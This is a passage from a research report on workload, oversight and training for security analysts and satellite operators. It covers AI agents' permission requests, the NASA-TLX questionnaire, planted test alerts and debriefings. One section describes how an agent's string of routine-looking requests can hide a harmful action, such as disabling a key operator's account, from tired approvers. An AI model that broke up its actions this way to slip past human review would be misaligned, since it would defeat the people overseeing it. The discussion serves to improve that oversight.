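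These habits offer some protection from automation bias, because an analyst who asks what a command does still has to decide whether it matters. But the logs don't record whether analysts checked the answers. The average analyst asked only about seven questions a month, and 41% of the conversations were one-offs. The study covers one organisation and a chatbot that analysts consulted when they wished, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat an agent that gave a verdict on every alert.

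Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found similar caution among practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which they interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most interviewees valued language models for repetitive work such as reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analysing incidents. As interviewees handed over more work, they worried less about false positives and more about people missing attacks because they relied too much on the models. They also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the models.

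Many organisations have already gone further than the interviewees wanted. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports that 39% of respondents to a Dropzone AI survey used AI for autonomous investigations. Dropzone AI sells such tools, and its survey does not establish how many of those organisations let the AI close alerts without review.

### Approval fatigue

An organisation that does not trust an agent to act alone can make it ask for permission. Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to scrutinise these requests less after approving many harmless ones. It resembles alert fatigue, except that the agent acts when a tired analyst approves a request, whereas no action follows when one ignores an alert.

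Suppose an agent investigates 40 alerts a day and asks permission five times for each. Reviewing the 200 requests takes an analyst six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each, which is most of a shift, or 33 minutes at ten seconds each. If one request in 500 would cause harm, the analyst sees one every two and a half days and gets almost no practice in recognising it. The analyst also has an immediate incentive to approve, because the agent then carries on working, whereas a refusal may leave the analyst to finish the investigation by hand. Research on unreliable alerts and rare signals suggests that the analyst's scrutiny is likely to decline under these conditions, although those experiments did not involve permission requests.

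Frequent requests can also hide the purpose of an action. An agent might ask to read a list of accounts, then to open an administrator's session, then to disable an account. Each step could look routine to someone who sees it between other tasks, even if the account belongs to the only operator who can command a satellite during the next pass. A single request that named the account and the consequence of disabling it would be easier to judge.

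*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators must understand why an agent took an action to judge whether to intervene. A bare request to disable an account does not explain why. But a persuasive explanation could lead operators to accept a mistake, as the reasons attached to the planted "benign" verdicts may have done in Microsoft's trial. An explanation helps most when it includes evidence that the operator can check quickly in another system, such as whether the account's owner is on shift.

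Approval fatigue is hard to detect afterwards because the log entry is the same whether someone considered a request carefully or approved it without reading it. A short time between opening a request and approving it can be a sign of fatigue, but it may also mean that an expert recognised a routine case.

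## Measuring workload and oversight performance

A team has to measure workload and decision quality separately to tell a tired analyst's quick approval from an expert's. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Most researchers measure it with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Hart and Staveland developed for pilots of automated aircraft and published in 1988.

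### How the NASA-TLX works

After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100, in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A higher number always means more workload, so 100 for performance means the operator did badly.

The full version also asks which aspects mattered most. The operator sees every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight *w*, from 0 to 5. If *r* is the rating, the two versions of the total are

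$$\text{weighted} = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{15} \qquad\qquad \text{raw} = \frac{\sum r_i}{6}$$

Suppose a satellite operator has to deal with the São Paulo alert during a pass. On the same night, an analyst in a quiet SOC struggles with a search tool that keeps failing.

| Scale | Operator's rating | Operator's weight | Analyst's rating | Analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 85 | 4 | 65 | 2 |
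| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 85 | 3 |
| Effort | 75 | 3 | 75 | 4 |
| Frustration | 70 | 1 | 90 | 5 |
| **Weighted score** | **77.7** | | **77.7** | |
| **Raw score** | **61.7** | | **61.7** | |

The operator's weighted score is (340 + 0 + 450 + 80 + 225 + 70) / 15 = 77.7, and the raw score is 370 / 6 = 61.7. The analyst has the same two scores for different reasons. The operator ran out of time, so sending the alert to someone else would have helped. The analyst had plenty of time but needed a working search tool. A manager who saw only the scores could not tell which remedy to choose.

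### Whether to use the weights

The weights raise the operator's score by 16 points, so it matters which version a team uses. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out that anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently will produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale can never count for more than a third of the total, and the bottom one counts for nothing. Physical demand has a weight of 0 in this example, so the operator would score 77.7 even if they had rated it 100 instead of 10. Two scales can get equal weights only if the person's answers are inconsistent. The researchers recommend other ways of setting weights, such as giving the most important scale 100 points and the others points in proportion to their importance. They consider the raw score justified only when all six scales matter about equally.

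Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting of the scale's six ratings obsolete. Hart and Staveland introduced it to reduce differences between people, but a later analysis attributed the reduction to averaging the six ratings, which the raw, unweighted score also does. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they show what each person found demanding. Their volunteers took a median of 156 seconds to complete the full version and 81 seconds to complete the raw one, and found the full version more frustrating. Only 20 people finished the study, seven of them with the full version. Those seven people's ratings averaged 65 with weights and 52 without, so a team that switched versions between exercises could mistake the effect of the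 new formula for a change in workload.

The largest of these datasets comes from *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026), which analysed ratings that 20 fighter pilots gave after 716 simulator missions. Raw and weighted scores ranked the missions similarly, which suggests that the choice between them matters less for ranking tasks. Physical demand added almost nothing. The average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration had a correlation of 0.83 with the raw total, partly because those three ratings make up half of it. Performance and effort varied together, largely independently of the other scales, so the three-rating average could miss an operator who kept up only by working much harder. For a control room, the raw version with all six ratings shown is a reasonable default.

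### What a score leaves out

People fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, so one set of ratings covers the whole task. If workload would rate 90 throughout a ten-minute pass and 20 for the next fifty minutes, the peak is 90 but the average is about 32. Babaei and colleagues cite work suggesting that ratings reflect the peak, the average and the total in unknown proportions. The hour could therefore be rated as fairly easy even though the operator was overloaded for ten minutes and failed to send a command.

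There is also no agreed score at which overload begins. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, though it varied by type of work and setting. Another review found scores from about 6 to 88, and people in two of its samples who only waited still scored 12 and 15. The satellite operator's scores are high by comparison, but they do not show that the demands exceeded the operator's capacity.

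Researchers disagree about whether the six NASA Task Load Index ratings should be averaged. Babaei and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload grows, so a rise from 40 to 50 may not represent the same extra work as a rise from 80 to 90. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) argue against combining the scales at all in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. Analysing the scales separately avoids the problem, but making six comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so Pahr and Di Bartolomeo note that researchers then need stricter statistical tests.

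The most serious problem for oversight is that people adapt when demands rise. They may try harder or lower their goals. An analyst who starts closing alerts in bulk might honestly report an easier shift than a colleague who checks each one. The workload score would then improve because the analyst had stopped doing part of the job.

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire detects a harder task. They had 98 people type by pressing one key whenever the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People needed about twice as many steps per character in the hard version (11.8 against 5.6), but their average raw questionnaire scores did not differ significantly (48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one). The researchers conclude that the scale may be insensitive.

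The study's figures suggest another explanation. The steps in the hard version were half as long, so both groups took just under six seconds per character. Each person also saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. The result is a good reason to have the same operators rate several conditions, but weak evidence that operators would fail to notice a real increase in workload.

### Measures during the task

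Other methods can capture changes that a questionnaire at the end would miss, but most disturb the operator or are hard to interpret outside a laboratory.

| Method | What it detects | Disturbance | Accuracy outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-question workload rating, repeated | Rises and falls in how busy the operator feels | A few seconds each time | Fair, but operators may skip it when busiest |
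| Secondary task, such as responding to a tone | Spare capacity | High, because it adds work | Poor during live operations |
| Questions while the simulation is frozen | What the operator knows at that moment | High, because all work stops | Good in a realistic simulator, unusable in live operations |
| Questions while work continues | What the operator knows or can quickly find | Moderate | Uncertain, because fast searching looks like understanding |
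| Heart measures | Bodily effort and arousal | Low once the sensor is on | Uncertain, because stress and movement also affect them |
| Eye measures | Where people look, and changes in pupil size and blinking | Low to moderate | Uncertain, because lighting affects pupils and looking is not understanding |
| Brain measures | Electrical or blood-flow changes linked to mental effort | Moderate, because of the headset | Weakest when people move and talk |

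The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a common one-question workload rating. Repeating it during a pass would show a peak that the NASA-TLX might average out. A secondary task is less suitable for a control room because it can add to the workload it is meant to measure. A team could instead time an existing duty, such as acknowledging routine messages. This would disturb operators less, though a slow reply might only mean that the message was unimportant.

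Situation awareness needs its own measures, because an operator can feel relaxed and still be mistaken about what is happening. In *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness*, Nikolov, Perez and Mees (2024) plan an exercise in which analysts investigate a simulated intrusion. The simulation would freeze and the screens would go blank at five random moments, none of them in the first four minutes. Analysts would then answer questions about what they had noticed (when did the phishing email arrive?), what it meant (how did the intruder stay in the network?) and what might happen next (which ways back in does the intruder still have?). Each answer would score 0 or 1, with a separate total for each of the three kinds of question.

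The main weakness of freezing is that it relies on memory, and an analyst might know where to find a fact without remembering it. Nikolov and colleagues also describe asking questions while the work continues and timing the answers, which avoids blank screens but may distract people. Self-ratings of situation awareness are easier to collect, but people who have misunderstood a situation usually don't know it. An expert observer can rate behaviour without interrupting, but has to guess what the operator is thinking. The paper sets out a plan and reports no results, so it does not show which method works best in a SOC.

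Body measurements are continuous and don't depend on what people are willing to admit. However, *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed which signals are most reliable. Mansikka and Virtanen cite earlier work with fighter pilots in which questionnaires were as sensitive and reliable as heart measures, especially in simulators. Workload measures also often give conflicting results. In Babaei and colleagues' experiment, the NASA-TLX had a correlation of only 0.23 with a second workload questionnaire. A team should therefore not assume that a heart monitor can validate a questionnaire, because the two may measure different things.

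### Measuring decisions about alerts

None of these methods measures whether the operator made the right decision. In Babaei and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between NASA-TLX scores and typing performance was −0.23, so the scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance. A team has to measure decisions directly, and it needs several measures because any one of them can improve while oversight gets worse.

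Suppose a SOC has 160 hours a month to examine 1,600 alerts, 20 of which are attacks. In April, managers start rewarding analysts for closing alerts quickly.

| Measure | Definition | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Average time from opening an alert to closing or escalating it | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Alerts never examined | Share of alerts that nobody opens | 40% | 0% |
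| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are attacks | 56% | 80% |
| Missed attacks | Share of attacks that analysts close or never open | 50% | 60% |

Three of the four measures improved from March to April, so a SOC that did not know how many attacks it had missed would have concluded that its performance had improved. In March, analysts opened 12 of the 20 attacks and caught 10. In April they opened all 20 but caught only 8, because they no longer had time to recognise the less obvious ones. Precision rose from 10 correct escalations out of 18 to 8 out of 10 because the analysts escalated only the clearest cases.

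Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2026 that analysts whose managers count closed tickets or closing times have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* adds that ticket counts come from IT service desks, which have a different job. Users will complain if a service desk closes a ticket before their problem is fixed, but a security team gets no such prompt from an intruder it has missed.

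Time to decision is still useful if the SOC also records how long each alert waited before someone opened it. The waiting time shows whether the team has enough capacity, and the time spent examining each alert shows how much of that capacity it uses. Averages can hide a few alerts that waited all night, so the slowest tenth is worth reporting separately.

A fifth measure is the decline in accuracy over a shift. Ndichu and colleagues define it as

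$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

where *Q*(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy *t* hours into the shift. Overall accuracy is a poor choice for *Q* when attacks are rare. An analyst who closed every alert in the example unread would be right 98.75% of the time, at the start of the shift and at the end. Separate figures for attacks and harmless alerts avoid this. The alerts at both ends of the shift also have to be equally difficult, or a run of hard cases at 5 a.m. will look like tiredness.

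### Planted test alerts

A SOC rarely knows how many attacks it missed. At the NCSA, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. An analyst there who examined 50 alerts a day would see one such alert about every 260 working days, far too few to calculate a miss rate. Adding test alerts with known answers to the ordinary queue solves this problem.

A SOC can make test alerts by replaying the records of an old attack with new names, addresses and dates, or by running a harmless imitation of an attack on a spare machine and letting the usual tools detect it. Someone outside the shift writes down the correct decision for each alert beforehand and keeps the list secret. The analysts should know that the SOC runs such tests, but not when. Somebody has to be ready to intervene before an analyst responds to a test alert by phoning a customer or isolating a computer that controls a satellite.

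Tests need planted harmless alerts as well as planted attack alerts, because otherwise an analyst who escalated everything would get a perfect score. With both, the SOC can calculate an analyst's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and use them to determine whether the analyst has become worse at telling attacks from harmless alerts or only more reluctant to escalate.

According to Nikolov and colleagues, researchers know the right answers for artificial test data but struggle to imitate the noise of a real network, while recordings of real networks have the noise but no reliable answers. Planting test alerts in a live queue provides real noise and known answers for the planted alerts. An escalated alert that was not planted still needs a proper investigation because it might be a real attack.

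Test alerts have limits too. If analysts catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so a small change from one month to the next means little. Frequent tests raise the share of apparent attacks in the queue, which probably makes analysts better at spotting them. Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests, for instance because the replayed alerts contain names of computers that don't exist. The tests also cover only attacks that raise an alert, and so exclude cases such as a stolen account that the tools never notice.

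Researchers have used alerts with known answers to measure the effect of workload. *Network Defense and Team Cognition* (Bradbury, 2016) describes an experiment in which teams of three classified 30 alerts in 30 minutes and then 144 in an hour. Accurate detection fell by 16% in the second session, when alerts came 2.4 times as fast. Because the busy session always came second, tiredness may account for part of the fall. Bradbury's own exercise reduced this problem by presenting three attacks of increasing difficulty and then repeating the first. Since the attack was the same, a difference between the first and last rounds would reflect practice or fatigue.

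### A plan for one control-room exercise

Suppose a satellite company wants to know whether operators can safely handle security alerts during a pass. It could ask eight operators to each work a simulated three-hour shift, with six ten-minute passes and twenty minutes after each.

Every operator would receive 12 planted alerts, six of them attacks and six harmless lookalikes, among a larger number of routine ones. Three of the six passes would each contain two planted alerts, and the other six planted alerts would arrive between passes. The first and last passes would be equally difficult and contain no planted alerts, so that comparing them would reveal any effect of practice or tiredness. The six alerts that arrived during passes for half the operators would arrive between passes for the other half, and vice versa, so that one unusually hard alert could not distort the comparison.

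| When | What to record | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | The right answer for each planted alert, the tasks for each pass, and the result that would justify a change | None |
| Start of the shift | Experience, recent sleep and hours already worked | About two minutes |
| Throughout | Commands sent, command errors, and when the operator opens and decides on each alert | None, because the software logs them |
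| Fifth minute of every pass | A one-question workload rating | A few seconds |
| End of two passes chosen at random | Answers to six questions about the satellite and the network, with the screens blank | About three minutes |
| After every pass | The six NASA-TLX ratings, without weights | Under two minutes |

The one-question rating comes at the same moment in every pass so that the interruption affects all passes equally. The screens go blank only after a pass ends, so the questions that follow take no time from it. They might cover the battery's last reading, whether the satellite accepted every command, and what the satellite will do before the next pass. Operators should answer them before the NASA-TLX, while they still remember the details.

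The main comparisons are of the same operator's passes with and without alerts, and of alerts that arrive during passes with those that arrive between them. An operator who judges every alert correctly but sends a wrong command has not coped. Workload ratings help explain the errors. A high rating with few errors suggests that the operator is coping through effort and may not be able to keep it up for a whole night. If the rating is low and many alerts are unopened, the operator has probably stopped doing the security task.

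Eight operators would face 24 planted attacks during passes and 24 between passes, which is enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. Following the reporting checklist of Babaei and colleagues, the company should also record which version of the NASA-TLX it used and decide in advance whether to analyse the total or the separate scales, so that it cannot pick whichever gives the more welcome result.

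### Predicting workload by simulation

Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI model could predict NASA-TLX scores before anyone does the task. They asked 162 people to draft emails, buy things on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic, a more complex and a badly presented version of one task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the scores. It did best when it took the role of a human and carried out the task first, and its average ratings then had a correlation of up to 0.834 with people's.

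That figure makes the predictions look better than they are because it covers all six scales together, including physical demand, which is easy to predict as low for computer work. The model's estimates could also be far too low. For the basic email task, people's ratings averaged 48 and the model's averaged about 10. On the website, people found bad presentation more demanding than added complexity, but the model predicted the opposite.

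A satellite company could use such a simulation to find obvious problems in a new alert screen before operators test it. The website result is a reason not to use the model to choose between two designs with different faults. Kuo and colleagues do not intend the simulation to replace studies with people. It could not replace the control-room exercise, because it involves no real fatigue or responsibility for a satellite, and a predicted workload score does not show which attacks an operator would miss.

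## Debriefing and training

Measurements can show that operators make more mistakes during a satellite pass, but often not why. To find out, a team can hold a debriefing after an exercise or incident. A debriefing is a structured review of what happened, why it happened, and what to change. The US military has used debriefings for decades and calls them after-action reviews.

### How a debriefing works

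*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) defines a debriefing by four features: participants work out the lessons themselves, the aim is to improve rather than judge, the discussion covers specific events, and the evidence comes from more than one source. Under this definition, a manager who reads out a list of an analyst's errors is giving feedback rather than holding a debriefing.

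A team could review its handling of an alert in six steps:

1. Rebuild the timeline from the logs before anyone discusses it, including when each alert appeared, when someone opened it and which commands went to the satellite. The clocks on different systems have to agree, or a response may seem to come before its cause.
2. Ask each person what they saw and believed at each decision, preferably before they hear their colleagues' answers.
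3. Compare those accounts with what the systems knew at the time. The missing fact may have been on the operator's screen, on another team's screen or nowhere.
4. Look for causes that would also affect someone else in the same position. "The analyst was careless" gives nobody anything to fix.
5. Give each change an owner and a deadline.
6. Repeat the scenario to find out whether the changes worked.

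Stopping at the first plausible explanation can leave the real cause in place. Childers (2013), in *Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations*, describes a team that responded to a satellite receiver problem by switching to the spare without consulting the main contractor. No one discovered until years later that a command error had caused the problem.

### Hindsight and blame

For the second step, a team can borrow from the critical decision method, an interview technique that Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly by talking to fire commanders. The interviewer and the analyst go over one incident several times. The analyst first tells the story without interruption, and the two of them then put the events in order and mark the decisions. For each decision, the interviewer asks what the analyst noticed, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered.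 In the last round, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether the analyst would have closed the São Paulo alert if the account had belonged to an administrator, or whether a beginner would have closed it.

These questions can reveal clues that experts use without being aware of them. But the answers rely on memory, so the team still needs the logs. An interview can take an hour or two, so the method suits one or two important decisions better than a whole shift.

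Everyone in a debriefing knows how the incident ended, which makes it hard to judge earlier decisions fairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about obscure historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The antivirus provider's email to Ireland's health service now looks like an obvious warning, because the ransomware ran the next morning.

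A facilitator can reduce the bias by showing the screen as it was, with all the other alerts still on it. A stronger check is to give the same screen to colleagues who don't know the outcome. If most of them also close the alert, retraining the original analyst will probably achieve little. Reviewing some decisions that turned out well helps too, since an analyst may have caught an attack by luck.

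People are less candid when they fear punishment. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals in which people who expected punishment were more defensive and less willing to share information. Candour matters particularly in the oversight of automated tools, where often only the analyst knows whether they read a request before approving it. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US health agency AHRQ, advises leaders to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals for what didn't. A company can help by keeping debriefings separate from disciplinary procedures and telling staff beforehand who will see the notes.

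### Whether debriefing improves performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies that measured performance before and after a debriefing. The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average debriefed person or team at about the 75th percentile of an undebriefed group, 25 points above the middle. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this rise in rank as a 25% improvement, but it does not mean that a SOC would miss 25% fewer attacks.

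Three samples had unusually large effects, and leaving them out changes some of the conclusions.

| Type of debriefing | Samples | Effect, all samples | Effect without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefing, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debriefing, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
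| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The researchers recommend matching the debriefing to its goal, for example by discussing teamwork and then measuring the team's performance, but most of the apparent advantage comes from two outliers. A facilitator plausibly helps, but only two samples lacked one. Video and other recordings made almost no difference, and neither did the length of the debriefing, which averaged 18 minutes. A SOC can therefore start with short, simple debriefings.

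The effect of debriefing was larger when people rated performance (1.07) than when researchers used objective measures (0.58), perhaps because some raters knew who had been debriefed. Many studies also did not randomly assign people to groups. More than half of the samples (28) were medical, and the analysis has no separate category for cyber defence.

Keiser and Arthur's (2021) later meta-analysis of 61 studies found an average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). This larger figure is not necessarily more accurate, because the Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the meta-analysis as fairly low in quality. It did not analyse how much results varied between studies, and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Muñoz et al. also cite a review of critical care in which 16 of 22 studies of technical performance supported debriefing. Resuscitation teams, like satellite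 operators, work under severe time pressure, but they usually know that they have an emergency. There is fairly strong evidence that debriefing helps people, but its value for catching attacks among false alerts is an extrapolation.

SOCs also have little guidance on how to use their detailed logs in a debriefing. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) examined 91 studies and found that technology was common but usually not the main focus. In 92% of the debriefings, it helped with the task under review.

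### An invented exercise

In an invented example, a satellite company runs an exercise with eight operators, who handle security alerts while controlling a simulated satellite. Their time-pressure ratings on the NASA-TLX average 30 between passes and 84 during them. During one pass, an operator closes an alert about a São Paulo login as harmless, although the login is a real attack in this scenario. The debriefing team compares the logs with the operator's account.

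| Time into pass | Logs | Operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| 4:05 | The login alert appears in ninth place on the list | "I was checking a command and didn't look" |
| 4:40 | The operator sends the command | "While I waited, I saw an old certificate warning in third place" |
| 4:52 | Two related alerts raise the login's severity, and it moves to third place | "I was looking at the command screen" |
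| 4:54 | The operator closes the alert in third place | "I closed the certificate warning" |

From the logs alone, the operator seems to have dismissed an attack after two seconds. The operator's account suggests that they closed the wrong alert because the list re-sorted itself while they were sending commands. To test this, the team replays the other passes and asks the operators which alerts they meant to close. Of 48 alerts that they closed while sending commands, five were the wrong ones, each closed just after the list had moved.

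The team assigns an engineer to keep the order of the list fixed during commanding, and a trainer to draft a drill in which operators read the account name aloud before closing an alert. The team then repeats the scenario with new names and times. Each operator works one pass under each of four conditions, in varying order, and closes six alerts per pass.

| Condition | Wrong alerts closed, of 48 | Average time-pressure rating |
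|---|---|---|
| Old list, no drill | 5 | 84 |
| Old list, with drill | 2 | 88 |
| Fixed list, no drill | 0 | 82 |
| Fixed list, with drill | 0 | 87 |

The team used the ratings to find the right part of the shift, but the moving list caused the wrong closures. The drill prevents some errors with the old list but adds time pressure, and with the fixed list there are no errors left for it to prevent. Time pressure hardly falls under any condition. If the team had introduced both changes together, it might have credited the drill with a benefit that came from the fixed list.

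The result is still uncertain because a true error rate of 2% could easily produce no errors in 48 attempts. The company should also check that a fixed list does not hide an urgent new alert for too long.

### Training air traffic controllers to recognise attacks

*Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few experiments on training operators to notice attacks. It tested a half-day course on eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers. Aircraft broadcast their position and identity through a system called ADS-B, and an attacker can send false messages. The experiment used a program called the Attack Simulator to imitate six problems, including duplicate aircraft, false altitudes and aircraft that ignored instructions.

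Each controller completed three 25-minute runs. The first was unscored practice. Before the second, the researchers briefed the controllers on the types of attack, and before the third they showed them a video of what the attacks would look like. Controllers earned up to 100 points for identifying an attack quickly and lost 100 for a wrong answer or no answer within eight minutes. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the difficulty and number of attacks.

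| Average result | Second run | Third run | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | −391 | −199 | Yes |
| Workload, of 100 | 43.7 | 35.3 | No |
| Worry, of 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Confidence in spotting malicious aircraft, of 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | No |

Seven of the eight improved, though every score in both runs was negative. The paper reports an average improvement of about 49%, but a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The average score of −391 per attack is also hard to interpret, because missed attacks alone could not produce it if the penalty for each was at most 100 points. Either the controllers made several wrong reports for every attack, or the calculation differed from the description.

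The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the video, practice or both, as Hagl and colleagues acknowledge. Random timing also gave each controller different attacks in each run. A more serious limitation for operators with two jobs is that the researchers did not analyse how well the controllers managed the traffic. The controllers might have caught more attacks by paying less attention to the aircraft.

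Three participants doubted that the simulator had improved their awareness or their ability to respond. One explained that it is hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. Another said the simulator lacked the equipment that usually helps them tell a pilot's error from an attack. A satellite company that copied this course should let operators use their normal tools and test the operators again months later.

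### What predicts success in a crisis exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a team discusses a simulated crisis and decides how to respond, usually without defending real computers. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) analyses 23 teams, nearly all of them student teams, in five such exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams had about 90 minutes to complete up to 18 tasks, such as investigating suspicious connections, advising users and writing a report.

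The researchers classified the thinking in each team's emails on a six-level scale, from remembering facts to creating something new, and compared it with the level each task required. For example, a team that asked for more logs when the task required a decision about whether to notify the authorities would have a mismatch. Each step up on a three-point measure of mismatch cut the odds of completing a task by about 35%.

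Facilitators can usefully look for this mismatch, but it explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The researchers also gave the highest mismatch score to tasks with no emails, which made up a fifth of the total and were mostly simple jobs such as blocking an address. The measure therefore partly reflects whether a team wrote anything.

A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the activity logs predicted success much better than one that used only the levels of thinking. Given one completed and one failed task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the other model. Most of the better model's strongest predictors were abstract numerical features of the text, which a trainer could not easily turn into advice. The study also left out the teams' conversations and did not test what anyone had learned.

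### Adapting exercises to the trainee

Exercises teach little if they are too easy and may only frustrate trainees if they are too hard. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (Nespoli, Albaladejo-González and colleagues, 2024) describes a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that gives less help to trainees who solve problems easily and more to those who struggle. It also describes wristbands that feed a stress detector, so that instructors can see how trainees cope with pressure. Teachers and students rated the range's usefulness at 4.57 out of 5 after watching a video demonstration, which shows that they liked the idea but does not show that it improved their skills.

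*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a doctoral project that aimed to use physiological data to identify which tasks cause cyber defenders stress or high workload, then generate training scenarios around those tasks. The project was described as a plan, without results. A raised heart rate does not show whether a trainee needs an easier scenario or more practice at the difficult one.

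Organisers can adapt an exercise by watching how participants behave. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes an exercise in which software suggests the next event and a human organiser chooses or changes it. If participants struggle with an obvious problem, the organiser pauses for less than 15 minutes to review how to tackle it. The pause lets participants apply the lesson immediately, but it interrupts a long period of pressure, so the exercise cannot measure how they would have coped without help. Adaptive exercises are also harder to compare because each team faces different events.

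### Crew resource management

Crew resource management trains people to share information, question one another and divide up work under pressure. It began in aviation in the late 1970s, after accidents in which crews communicated badly, including the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife. Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that satellite operators need it too. They found only isolated cases of such training for people who work with uncrewed spacecraft, including one for a NASA team that assesses collision risks.

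The approach assumes that errors will happen and tries to catch them before they do harm. In Goldberg and Waltz's example, a tired senior operator misjudges a late collision warning, but a junior colleague checks the satellite's path and speaks up in time. Similar checks could help when the São Paulo alert arrives during a pass. The SOC analyst would name the account, the operator would repeat the name before confirming who was using it, and anyone in the room could question the answer. Training would also permit a junior operator to interrupt a senior one who was sure an intrusion was a fault.

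High workload may weaken some kinds of teamwork before others. Rauffet mentions a study of a cyber team whose members gave one another less emotional support when workload was high, but just as much technical help. A team that still exchanges facts efficiently may therefore be under more strain than it seems.

Goldberg and Waltz offer arguments and case studies but no trial. Their cases include the loss of two space shuttles, where engineers' warnings did not reach the right people, and a 2009 collision between two satellites. Famous disasters are weak evidence for a training method, because communication problems look decisive in hindsight and may have been just as common on missions that succeeded. The satellite collision also involved poor tracking data and two separate organisations, problems that better teamwork in one control room would not have fixed.

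Their case for regular refresher training is stronger. They cite research showing that people forget emergency procedures faster than routine ones, and satellite operators rarely get to practise responding to an intrusion. Childers also recommends rehearsals and training under stress, and describes an operator who sent a command to the wrong satellite from the wrong console. A drill for that mistake should use the real console layout, because the layout caused the mistake and a classroom discussion would leave it out.

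### What satellite exercises rehearse

Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, first included a satellite mission control system in 2021. Cowan (2021), in *Locked Shields cyber exercise practices for loss of satellites*, reports that more than 2,000 people from 30 countries took part over four days. Teams defended about 5,000 virtual systems against more than 4,000 attacks while reporting incidents and handling legal and media questions. Teams that lost the satellite system also lost the data they needed to understand the military threat, so the exercise rehearsed the wider consequences of an attack as well as the technical defence.

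The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Space ISAC), an industry group, runs smaller tabletop exercises. Kratos' *Space Industry Leverages Tabletop Wargames and ZTA to Tackle Novel Cyber Threats* (2024) describes one called Hera's Revenge, in which companies that rent out ground stations faced an attack on their entry points. Participants received a warning of service outages, then had to investigate and restore service. The organisers drew lessons about trust and about sharing information with governments and other companies. Viasat had to share information in a similar way during the KA-SAT attack, when outside enquiries added to its staff's work.

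Neither account records how many alerts each operator received, how long the alerts waited or how many went unopened. The number of attacks is a poor substitute for these figures. Newer software could collect more detail. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform with a scenario that combines false satellite navigation signals with ransomware. The platform can score how long trainees take, how many correct actions they perform, whether they act in the right order and whether they finish a task. One sample measure counts the commands a trainee enters in mission control software, but a trainee could score well on it while ignoring every security alert. The researchers have not yet evaluated the platform in a systematic trial.

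### What changes when operators expect an attack

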